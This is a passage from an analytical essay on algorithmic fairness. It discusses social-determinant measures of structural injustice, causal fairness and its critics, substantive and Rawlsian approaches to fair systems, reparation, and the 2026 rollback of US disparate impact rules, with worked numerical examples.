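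Birhane can give a better reply by appealing to her demand to start with those most affected, who may not be the people who speak for a community. Suppose an elder runs the savings club and skips the turn of any woman who defies her husband. If the welfare office consults only the elder, it will protect the club and miss the women's complaint. To recognise that complaint as one about injustice, the office needs a standard for judging relationships, and Anderson supplies one by asking whether the people in them stand as equals. Critics of the elder could also appeal to Ubuntu's own ideal of mutual concern, so the criticism need not come from outside.

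### Choosing without a rule

Birhane says that she offers no list of solutions, and she describes ethics as a habit. This leaves the welfare office without a clear way to decide if the people it affects most disagree with each other. Members of savings clubs may want the office to stop reading bank records, while families waiting for their first payment want the faster checks that those records allow. Both groups are poor and could lose their homes.

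Defenders can point out that fairness measures don't settle such choices either, since the impossibility result means people must choose between separation and sufficiency. But once somebody has chosen a measure, anyone with the data can check whether a tool meets it. Kwak and Stefflbauer try to make relational ethics similarly practical by comparing it with accessibility standards, which require designers to accommodate people whom digital products would otherwise exclude. They propose accommodating those most at risk of algorithmic harm in the same way, and borrowing clear definitions of harm and responsibility from analytic philosophy. This would work best for harms that designers can test for, such as an application form that has no place to explain a shared deposit.

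Anderson's view and the domination account also provide a partial rule. Whichever checks the office adopts, it should not stop anyone's benefit without giving a reason and allowing an appeal. An inspector could verify whether it complies. The rule doesn't settle whether to use bank records or slower checks, so the office would have to choose and defend its choice to the claimants who lose by it.

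## Attempts to measure structural injustice

Structural injustice has no test as simple as the one for separation. Some computer scientists think it could have one if researchers also recorded facts beyond race and sex, such as which schools and clinics are near a person's home. Critics suspect that this would repeat the mistake of reducing fairness to a formula.

### From groups to circumstances

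In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness research relies too heavily on "sensitive attributes", which are legally protected traits such as race and sex. They want researchers to measure "social determinants" as well, which are features of a person's circumstances such as school funding or air pollution. Kasirzadeh, who invented the example of Mandy and her unaffordable rent, is a co-author.

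A variable has to meet three conditions to count as a social determinant. It must describe a place, institution or policy, so that everyone there shares the same value. Social forces, such as public investment, must explain much of its variation from place to place. If it is a statistic about residents, the area's boundaries must not depend on the residents' characteristics. School funding per pupil in a zip code area meets all three. The zip code itself does not, because it is only a label and can't be improved. The racial makeup of a zip code area qualifies, but that of a redlined district does not, because officials drew those districts by race. This distinction is slight, since the makeup of a zip code area may be just as closely tied to past segregation.

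Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants from poor areas and 70% from rich ones, whatever their group. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 800 live in poor areas. Of 1,000 in group B, only 200 do. The lender approves 240 + 140 = 380 people in group A (38%) and 60 + 560 = 620 in group B (62%). The groups are 24 points apart, yet there is no gap inside either area. The lender could reach statistical parity by approving more people in group A, or it could approve the same share of applicants in each area:

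| Approved | Now | Correction by group | Equal approval by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor areas | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| A, rich areas | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| B, poor areas | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| B, rich areas | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| All of A | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| All of B | 62% | 62% | 50% |

After the correction by group, an audit by group finds nothing wrong. But members of group B in poor areas still have a 30% chance of approval, which is now lower than that of neighbours in the same conditions. Equalising approval rates across areas closes both gaps with the same 1,000 loans.

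Tang and colleagues call this kind of comparison "social determinant parity". If lenders treat it as a target, it can lead to loans that people can't repay, as statistical parity can. In that case it would be better to improve the areas. An audit by area can also miss discrimination between groups. If the lender approved 25% of group A and 50% of group B in poor areas, the overall rate there would still be 30%. Auditors therefore need information about both area and group, and Tang and colleagues recommend checking the usual fairness measures separately within each type of area.

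### Incomes and cancer screening

Datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods leave out addresses. To study the effect of this omission, Tang and colleagues linked 2023 census records from California to an index that ranks areas by socioeconomic deprivation. The median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treated Black women as a single group would miss these differences. However, lower incomes in the areas ranked as more deprived are to be expected, because the index measures economic disadvantage.

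In a second, more informative test, the researchers trained models to predict who had a high income, and adjusted them towards statistical parity between Black, white and Asian residents. In one simple model that included the deprivation index, the largest gap between groups fell to 1.7 percentage points overall. But it was 17.6 points in the most deprived areas, where the model predicted a high income for 54% of white residents, 46% of Black residents and 36% of Asian residents. The gaps were smaller in some other models. The test shows that near-parity across a whole state can conceal large gaps within areas, and that giving a model information about areas doesn't necessarily remove them.

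Tang and colleagues also studied screening records for about 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital system. White women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in richer areas, although the same guideline applied everywhere. Comparing patients only by race and sex could not have revealed this delay. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poorer area, 1,367 led to early detection when women started screening at the ages usual there, and 1,461, about 7% more, when they started at the ages usual in the richer area. The researchers do not claim to know what causes the delay. Poor transport is one possibility, but a health system would have to investigate before deciding whether to pay for buses or open another clinic.

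### Quotas in unequal regions

The paper's main theoretical result concerns a selective college that reserves places for an under-represented minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, where the minority is concentrated. Applicants from the rich region tend to score higher, but within each region scores do not depend on race.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, and the college reserves 40 of its 100 places for them. It admits 20% of minority applicants and 7.5% of the others. In the model, these percentages are the same in both regions. A minority applicant from the rich region therefore has to be in that region's top 20%, while a non-minority applicant from the poor region has to be in the top 7.5% there.

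If 30% of applicants in the rich region score as well as the poor region's top 7.5%, the minority applicant from the rich region needs the higher score. Now suppose schools in the poor region improve, and only 15% of applicants in the rich region can match its top 7.5%. The non-minority applicant from the poor region then needs the higher score, despite having had the worse schools. The college can avoid this only if, at some score s,

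F_rich(s) / F_poor(s) ≥ η / η′,

where F is the share of a region's applicants who score at least s, η is the minority's admission rate divided by the college's overall rate, and η′ is the same ratio for everyone else. Here η/η′ is 2/0.75, or about 2.7. The left side is 4 at the relevant score before the schools improve and 2 afterwards. Tang and colleagues call it a paradox that a quota becomes more likely to create a new disadvantage as the regions become more equal. A larger quota also makes this more likely.

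The paradox depends on a step in the proof where the college admits the same share of each group from both regions, and so already accepts lower scores from the poor region. If the college instead used one cut-off for each group across both regions, a quota larger than the minority's share of applicants would require higher scores from non-minority applicants in the poor region than from minority applicants in the rich one, however unequal the regions were. So quotas can put poor non-minority applicants at a disadvantage, but this disadvantage does not generally get worse as regional inequality falls. The model also leaves out racial discrimination within schools, which is one reason for race-based remedies.

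The Supreme Court ruled racial quotas in American admissions unlawful in 1978 and effectively ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. A more practical comparison is the University of Texas, which guarantees places to students near the top of their high school class. In the model, such a plan moves places from the rich region to the poor one regardless of applicants' race.

### Causal and counterfactual fairness

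Separation and the other model-level measures depend only on statistical associations, while causal measures of fairness also take into account what produces those associations. According to Tang and colleagues, causal measures are based on what the prediction would have been if a person's race, sex or other protected feature had been different. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the prediction to stay the same when that feature is changed.

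Researchers separate direct from indirect effects by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the direct effect with an arrow from sex to admission, and the indirect effect with arrows from sex to department and from department to admission. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher keeps the department fixed and changes only the sex on the application form.

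The lending example has the same structure. If an applicant's group changes but her area does not, her chance of approval stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. If her group affects where she lives and her area changes too, the average chance of approval rises from 38% to 62%. The lender would therefore pass a test for direct discrimination but fail a test of counterfactual fairness that included the effect of area. Some researchers count only certain paths as unfair. A diagram shows which paths they chose, but they still have to justify the choice.

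### What makes up race and sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that these causal diagrams treat sex as a trait that exists apart from its social effects. The diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is wrong for social categories because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means in society.

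Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass and the Pope's authority help to make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than being effects of it. If all Catholics replaced Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Similarly, if people regard mathematics as a male subject, that is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in their society. A researcher who calculates how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to study mathematics as often as men is therefore describing a different society, and the answer may not show whether Berkeley discriminates in this one.

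Their other example shows why this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Rejecting women is a more serious kind of wrong because sex already affects which subjects people study and which careers others think suit them. Researchers set aside these "indirect effects" to isolate the direct one.

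The objection is strongest against calculations that change the circumstances of a whole group. It has less force against an experiment that sends employers identical CVs under men's and women's names, because this changes only what an employer believes about one applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the employer is still reacting to everything a woman's name suggests, so the experiment doesn't isolate sex from its social meaning. It can still provide evidence that the employer treats women worse. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a moral theory is needed to determine which treatment is wrong. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, and do not reject formal models.

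Their argument also applies to research on social determinants. If living in neighbourhoods that banks and governments have neglected is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, comparing Black and white residents of the same area leaves out part of what race is. Tang and colleagues offer the practical answer that researchers using a diagram with an arrow from race to education are led to imagine changing a child's race, while those using one that includes school funding can see something a government can change.

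### How institutions record race

Even a simple comparison between racial groups depends on how race was recorded. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is a product of institutions and social relations, and that fairness researchers wrongly treat it as a fixed attribute. They asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who analysed COMPAS, how Broward County had classified defendants by race. He did not know, so the origin of the racial categories in the field's best-known dispute is unclear. The county also listed "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the US census treated it as an ethnicity.

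A person may describe her race one way while others see it differently, and which description a study should use depends on its question. Suppose police see 100 people as Black and search 40 of them, and see another 100 as white and search 20, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that 20 of the people police saw as Black describe themselves as white, and that police searched eight of those 20. By self-description, police searched 32 of 80 Black people (40%) and 28 of 120 white people (23%), so the gap shrinks to 17 points. A study of police prejudice should use the race officers perceived. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may describe their race differently in later surveys, which would complicate a causal diagram in which race precedes imprisonment.

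Hanna and colleagues still want institutions to collect racial data, because without it nobody could compare how well a system works for different groups. They reject a proposal to replace race with categories that an algorithm derives from residential segregation. Racism works differently in courts, schools and workplaces, and people would probably interpret the new categories as race anyway.

They also want researchers to study racism directly. Rashida Richardson and her colleagues reviewed 13 jurisdictions that used predictive policing. In nine, the system used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team found this serious problem without comparing predictions for Black and white residents.

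### Narrower and broader measures

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, make structural injustice easier to test by defining it more narrowly. They begin with an ideal, such as everyone having enough to live on. Since no real system achieves its ideal, they measure how far people fall short, then test for structural injustice by checking whether the shortfall affects some groups more than others. Suppose everyone in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to every member of one small group. The grades vary little across the class, so the overall measurement may show no serious problem, but comparing the groups reveals the bias.

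They say that this is not Young's meaning of the term, and they warn against treating a passed test as proof of justice. The difference in meaning matters for someone like Sandy, the mother who could not find an apartment. If 10% of families in every group lack a decent home, the second check finds no structural injustice. The first check does show that the city fails to provide everyone with a home, so the method can detect her problem without classifying it as structural injustice. But neither check would identify the rules and habits that produce the shortage, which Young's theory is meant to explain.

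*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), defines "structural" much more broadly, to cover any setting in which relationships shape outcomes, including links in a network and positions in a ranking. For example, a navigation app may improve traffic across a city while steering customers away from shops in one neighbourhood. Comparing error rates would miss this harm, because the app can cause it without making a wrong prediction about the shopkeepers. But many relationships shape outcomes without being unjust, so this definition cannot replace a theory of injustice.

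The thesis also addresses the small samples that result whenever an audit divides people by both group and area. If a lender's true approval rate for a group is 50% and an auditor looks at 20 applicants, chance alone will produce a rate of 35% or lower, or 65% or higher, about a quarter of the time. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adjust to the group's size and can show when there is too little data to reach a conclusion.

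Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to measure a harm that relational theorists care about. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used "epistemic injustice" for wrongs people suffer as knowers. One form occurs when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Another occurs when people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. Quaresmini and colleagues represent such injustices as a deficit,

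Δ = |I* − I|,

where I* is the ideal condition and I the actual one. They then use indices from economics to track how deficits are spread across people over time, and test the approach on a simulated recommendation system that influences users' opinions.

I* is difficult to find. Suppose the woman with the savings club gives the welfare office ten explanations, nine of them true, but officials believe only five. Her credibility deficit is 0.4. But if the office judges truth by its own rule, which counts the club's payouts as her income, it may record only five of the explanations as true, and the measured deficit falls to zero. The software that Obermeyer studied had a similar problem because its standard of comparison, healthcare costs, already contained the injustice. Quaresmini and colleagues call their approach a deliberate simplification and accept that epistemic injustice cannot be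 reduced to how credibility is distributed.

### Whether better measures repeat the error

Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, argue that the problem comes from how computer scientists are trained to think. An algorithm needs explicit inputs, outputs and goals, and the analysis tends to leave out anything that doesn't fit this form. They call this way of thinking "algorithmic formalism". In their view, fairness measures add another number to the formal method but don't help anyone think beyond it. The same could be true of a measure of structural injustice. A lender could approve half the applicants in every area, as in the table above, while giving people in poor areas smaller loans at higher interest rates.

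But Green and Viljoen do not object to formal methods themselves, which are necessary for planning water supplies and school budgets. They compare computer science with American law in the late nineteenth century, when judges and scholars tried to reason from fixed principles and paid little attention to the results. The later legal realists kept much of the formal method but also examined how the law affected people. By analogy, a deprivation index is useful as long as the people using it also investigate what it leaves out.

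LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries* makes a related objection, that algorithmic methods will fail to capture injustice if they cannot represent politically relevant facts. This is partly an argument for better measurement. Tang and colleagues propose a way to represent some of these facts, such as school funding and access to clinics.

The main argument for measurement is that people can't audit an injustice they haven't measured, and Ferrara similarly holds that they can't correct unfairness until it is measured reliably. This is convincing when a harm is spread across many people, as with the three-year delay in cancer screening, which no single patient could have discovered. It is less convincing when people can see the injustice in a rule or a single case, such as a letter that stops a woman's benefit without giving a reason.

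Another reply is that critics often treat technical work as if it were all the same. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and found this "black box assumption" in the social criticism. The differences matter because an objection to one method may not apply to another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a problem for causal diagrams, but it does not show that error rates are useless. Methods also differ in what they require, since some need data on race and others need researchers to state in advance which social biases they expect. Dolata and colleagues also criticise technical researchers for some of the same mistakes as Selbst and colleagues do, such as assuming that a formula can capture an ethical idea without loss.

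Tang and colleagues recognise that their measures could be misused. A lender might use local deprivation as a legal substitute for race, or officials might redraw an area's boundaries to improve its figures. The researchers recommend using social determinants to audit areas, and barring their use in decisions about individuals unless someone documents a clear justification. They also recommend that auditors repeat the analysis with different boundaries. These safeguards need a regulator or another body with access to the lender's records. If that body found that the lender approved 30% of applications from poor areas and 70% from rich ones, it would still have to work out how much of the gap the lender could fix and how much depended on local jobs and schools.

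## What a fair system must do on structural accounts

Critics who think fairness depends on social structures disagree about what a regulator should demand after finding that a lender favours applicants from rich areas. Some want changes outside the model, such as better schools or milder consequences for people with bad scores. Others want lenders and courts to take account of the injustice behind a score, and sometimes not to build a model.

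### Green's three steps

Green contrasts formal equality, or treating like cases alike, with substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that put people in unequal positions before and after a decision. He argues that research on fairness measures has pursued formal equality. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", is a method for choosing reforms, and he warns against turning it into another formula.

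Green takes the method from three scholars who had faced similar dilemmas. The legal scholar Martha Minow observed that treating everyone the same can preserve past disadvantages, while special treatment can stigmatise its recipients. Elizabeth Anderson saw a choice between blaming people for their bad luck and insulting them with aid. Joseph Fishkin, also a legal scholar, studied high-stakes contests for opportunities among people who had unequal chances to prepare. From their work, Green concludes that such dilemmas seem inescapable only if one takes the surrounding institutions as fixed.

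In American college admissions, for example, people argue over whether to hold every applicant to one standard or to give disadvantaged applicants special treatment. If governments funded schools more equally, race would predict grades less well. Rejection would also harm applicants less if people without degrees had more routes to a comfortable life. Either change would give people less reason to argue over admissions standards.

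For algorithms, the method has three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Do the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If the answer to both is no, the ordinary fairness measures are good enough.
2. Look for reforms that reduce the disparities feeding the decision, or that reduce the harm following an unfavourable one.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms, and whether it would still help once real officials used it.

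The first step is the most open to dispute. Green admits that defenders of risk tools tend to answer no to both questions, even about bail. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in answering them, because they are generally better at recognising a hierarchy. Their involvement would give more people a say but wouldn't establish what counts as evidence.

### The pretrial case

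Green answers yes to both questions about pretrial detention. To narrow the racial gap in reoffending, he would improve access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and he cites research showing that each reduces crime. He would also repeal laws that criminalised behaviour in order to subjugate minorities. To reduce the harm to people judged risky, he would detain fewer people at every level of risk, offer them support, and limit the damage detention does to their trials and job prospects.

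He considers software only after that. Several states use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster, which probably helps poor and minority residents most. Other algorithms have helped people get welfare and housing. Statistical analysis has also documented how police stop-and-frisk searches affected minorities, and supported campaigns against the searches. A court could even keep a risk score but define risk more broadly, to include the harm detention does to a defendant and her family.

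The evidence for detaining fewer people is fairly good but limited. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the random assignment of cases to judges to compare strict and lenient judges. They found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. This method mainly measures the effect on defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release, so it provides little evidence about the few whom almost every judge would detain.

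Judges and software companies can't make every reform themselves, since a judge can't fund schools and a software company can't repeal laws. Green accepts that many of his reforms are out of reach for now, and borrows three tests for reforms from Erik Olin Wright: whether they are desirable, whether they would work, and whether they could win enough support. Each reform does some good on its own, so people can start with some before the whole programme is possible.

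### What the reforms do to the numbers

In the running example, half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome, and the tool wrongly flags 150 people in A and 60 in B. Suppose social reform cut A's base rate to 20%, the same as B's. The effect on A depends on whether anyone updates the tool:

| Group A | Now | Base rate 20%, tool updated | Base rate 20%, old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
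| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged rightly | 350 | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| FPR | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 37% |

In the middle column, the developer has kept the tool's flags correct 70% of the time. The tool's figures for A now match those for B, so separation, sufficiency and statistical parity all hold at once. The tool flags 200 people in A instead of 500. In the last column, the tool still makes errors at its old rates. It flags 380 people, nearly two-thirds of them wrongly, and violates all three measures.

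If the base rates stay the same but the court offers support to everyone it would have detained, the 210 people wrongly flagged no longer go to jail. The fairness measures conflict as much as before, because the predictions haven't changed, but less is at stake. The people with a complaint are now the 210 who need help and were missed by the tool. The tool misses 30% of those who need help in each group, and equal miss rates matter most when the court is offering support.

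The 490 people rightly flagged don't go to jail either. If support prevented a fifth of their new arrests, 392 people would still be arrested again, some of them for offences they couldn't have committed in jail. Green thinks governments can reduce detention without compromising public safety. His evidence makes that plausible for minor charges, and he cites support programmes that reduced reoffending, but this doesn't show that support would be enough for everyone a tool rates as high risk.

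### Gabriel's four requirements

Having argued that principles of justice apply to AI in major institutions, Gabriel draws four requirements from Rawls.

The first requirement is publicity, which means that people must be able to know the reasons for how institutions treat them, and to accept those reasons despite their different moral beliefs. In some public settings, an organisation therefore can't justify an AI system by its private goals alone. It also has to test the system before using it and explain the results in ordinary language. The welfare office that stopped a woman's benefit without giving a reason would fail this requirement, however accurate its model was.

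The second requirement protects basic liberties, including the rule of law. An official who applies a rule more harshly to one race violates this requirement, and so does biased software. Rawls let the list of liberties vary with a society's circumstances, including its technology. Gabriel thinks the list may now need to include a right to privacy, because AI systems can watch people and influence their behaviour.

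The next requirement is fair equality of opportunity, which means that people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. It isn't enough for employers to ignore these features when they read applications. Employers can't meet this requirement alone, since they can't give applicants the schooling they missed, but they can stop their software from rejecting everyone with a gap in employment.

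The last requirement, Rawls's difference principle, is that inequalities must work to the greatest advantage of the worst-off. Suppose the worst-off families in a city wait 24 months for housing. One system would cut their wait to 20 months and the average wait to 8. Another would cut their wait to 14 months and the average to 10. Both would help the worst-off families, but the principle favours the second, because Gabriel compares a system with alternative designs as well as with what it replaces.

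Rawls applied the principle to a society's institutions taken together, so the city might choose the faster system and compensate poor families in some other way. Gabriel answers that money paid afterwards can't make up for everything. A system can damage people's self-respect, and designers have chances to prevent this that a tax office doesn't. This is a good reason to consider the worst-off during design, but it only weakly supports requiring every tool to serve them as well as possible.

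### Caution about accurate predictions

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that an accurate algorithm can fail even the modest requirement to treat like cases alike. They imagine a mortgage lender whose model predicts defaults reliably. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live beside a polluting highway in a district where lenders once refused mortgages. A fourth is just as likely to default but has suffered no comparable injustice. The model treats all four the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that injustice makes the first three relevantly different from the fourth, and that the lender has a reason to treat them more leniently.

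The model can't make this distinction, because it learns only which features correlate with default. Injustice affects both the risk of default and features such as zip code, so the predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice lasts. If conditions improved, zip code would stop being informative, and a tool that nobody updated could make the errors shown in the last column of the table.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call it "doxastic negligence" to decide how someone deserves to be treated from an algorithm's output alone, even if the decision turns out to be right. A lender that sees a high risk score for an applicant should consider options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate or a referral to social services. It should ask whether a refusal would hurt her more than others, and whether its own staff are biased. If it can't tell how far injustice has affected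 her, it should give her the benefit of the doubt while it finds out more.

They expect the objection that so much caution would paralyse institutions. They reply that efficiency has little value if it spreads injustice, and that a lender can suspend judgement and still act. It could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups, or treat its refusals as open to revision.

This is more convincing for lending than for bail, where giving defendants the benefit of the doubt also puts possible victims at risk. Even in lending, leniency can harm borrowers, since those who default end up with worse credit scores. Finding out more about an applicant also intrudes on her privacy, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach acknowledge.

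Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's defence of caution also relies on the claim that decision-makers tend to have biases that match existing injustice. If so, giving the same people more discretion is risky. A written rule that favours applicants in doubtful cases would be safer than asking each loan officer to reflect, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do recommend such a rule where officers are unsure.

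### Social impact and reparation

Kassam and Marino (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* that an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification. They would use this test of discrimination instead of equality between groups. The same error rates can therefore be acceptable in one use and discriminatory in another.

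Car insurance shows the difference. Insurers usually aim to match each premium to the driver's expected claims, whatever causes the risk. A driver with a low-paid job and irregular hours may have to commute through areas with many accidents, and so pay more. Insurers may also raise premiums for people with poor credit. Kassam and Marino object to these higher premiums even when they are accurate, because Black Americans tend to be poorer and to have worse credit scores, and paying more makes them poorer still.

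Impact is harder to measure than this suggests. Suppose an insurer charges drivers their expected claims, which are $1,500 each for 200 drivers and $750 each for another 800. If it instead charges everyone the average, $900, the riskier drivers save $600 each and the others pay $150 more. If 120 of the riskier drivers and 180 of the others are Black, Black drivers as a group save $45,000. But 180 of the 300 pay more, and some of them may be poor. The judgement depends on whether one counts the group's total savings or the number of people who pay more.

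For criminal justice, Kassam and Marino endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. He argues that imprisonment harms Black communities more than white ones, so for some crimes a court should require a higher risk score before it detains a Black suspect. This follows from counting impacts, but in the running example, cutting group A's false positive rate to B's level meant missing most of the people in A who had the outcome. Their victims may live in the communities Huq wants to protect.

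Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang went further in 2021 and proposed what they call algorithmic reparation. They want people to build, adjust or scrap models to undo harm to oppressed groups, and they reject the hope that neutral software could reward merit in an unequal society. A bank that accepted this might lend on easier terms in districts it once refused to serve.

Unlike Green's reforms, reparation depends on who did the wrong and who suffered it. A bank that refused to lend in those districts plausibly owes their residents something, while a bank founded last year did them no such wrong. Deciding who should qualify is also hard. Selecting by race would include some people whom the wrong barely affected, and selecting by address would miss families who have moved away.

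### Participation and refusal

Gabriel and Green both want the people affected by a system to help make decisions about it. Gabriel draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that citizens have a right to be consulted about technologies with large enough effects. Without it, private companies would control too much of everyone's future. Green argues that people should be consulted before the only question left is which fairness measure to use. They should also help decide how to reform a policy and whether to use an algorithm at all.

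Consultation achieves little if officials can ignore what people tell them. A city could give a tenants' group the power to delay a contract for housing software, or the money to hire its own statistician. Residents may still disagree with each other. In a neighbourhood with many burglaries, some may want more police while others want fewer police stops. Theorists who support participation have to accept that people may choose a policy the theorists think is unjust.

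Some of those people will not want a system built at all. Green cites groups that have criticised seemingly neutral algorithms for entrenching unjust policies, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. He wants computer science students to learn that they can choose not to design something. Davis, Williams and Yang also include not building a system among their remedies.

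Refusing to build a system makes most sense when the decision itself is wrong, because even Green's perfect predictor would only make the injustice more precise. Refusal achieves less when somebody has to choose anyway. The housing agency has too few subsidies and must turn most families away with or without software. If a developer refuses to build the ranking, the agency will use a waiting list or a caseworker's judgment instead, and either may be worse for the families most at risk.

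### Where the requirements conflict

Gabriel concedes that his principles may conflict. The basic liberties support applying the same rule to every individual, while fair equality of opportunity supports similar outcomes for groups. When past injustice has made the groups unequal, a court can make their outcomes similar only by using a different threshold for each group, which means it no longer applies the same rule to everyone.

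Helping the worst-off can also conflict with reducing racial stratification. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants. It could give $1,000 to each of its 1,000 poorest residents, half of them Black and half white, or to each of 1,000 Black residents with middle incomes. The first plan satisfies the difference principle, but the second would narrow the racial gap more while giving the poorest nothing.

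Reparation is also hard to reconcile with publicity. Gabriel wants justifications that people can accept despite deep moral differences, but many people reject the idea that a present-day applicant should gain or lose because of a past wrong. Supporters can reply that existing scores also rest on a contested principle, that people should bear the consequences of risks that others created. If so, neither policy has the public justification that Gabriel requires.

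Reducing the harm of a bad score avoids some of these conflicts. A court that offers support to everyone it flags applies the same rule to all. In the running example, 500 of the 700 people who benefit belong to group A. The burden shifts to taxpayers, who pay for the support, and to anyone a released defendant harms.

### What discrimination law allows

Lawyers have a similar disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law should stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. On the antisubordination view, it should end the inferior position of some groups, even when that means taking group membership into account. Gabriel considers the antisubordination view closer to fair equality of opportunity.

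Kassam and Marino explain that American law has rules against both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason. A strength test that excludes more women than men may be lawful for hiring firefighters, who need the strength, but not for hiring teachers.

In employment, a common rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If an employer rejected everyone flagged by the tool in the running example, it would accept 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio is 62.5%, so the employer would probably have to show that the tool served a business need. The legal scholar Jason Bent points out that a tool's predictive power may itself satisfy this requirement. If so, a model could be lawful because it accurately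 predicts outcomes in an unequal society.

The employer can't safely fix the gap by setting a lower bar for group A, because that treats applicants differently by group. Green says that an openly higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often violate the rule against disparate treatment. Courts and police must also satisfy the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, under which judges are highly suspicious of any racial classification by the government. Huq's proposal and much of algorithmic reparation would face this obstacle.

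Developers have more freedom when no individual's result depends on her group. They can compare models that ignore race and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap. Green's reforms share this advantage, because a legislature can fund schools or stop detaining people for minor charges without classifying anyone by race.

### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies in the United States have been abandoning the rule against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). That December the Justice Department deleted it from its rules under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own rules (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory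 Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). By August the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The change in lending rules is especially relevant to credit-scoring models. Since 1977, the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" that covered unintended discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not agree with the agency.

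The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. These programmes are probably the closest thing in American lending to algorithmic reparation. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged lenders to offer such programmes.

The statutes are still in force. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes, and Congress wrote such claims into employment law in 1991. Agencies can't overrule the Court or Congress, and people can still bring their own lawsuits. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their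 own. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the CFPB's changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which the plaintiffs' lawyers published, gives the plaintiffs' case. Unless this suit or another succeeds, a lender whose model unintentionally produces a racial gap faces little risk from federal regulators, but it faces more if it sets different thresholds to close the gap.

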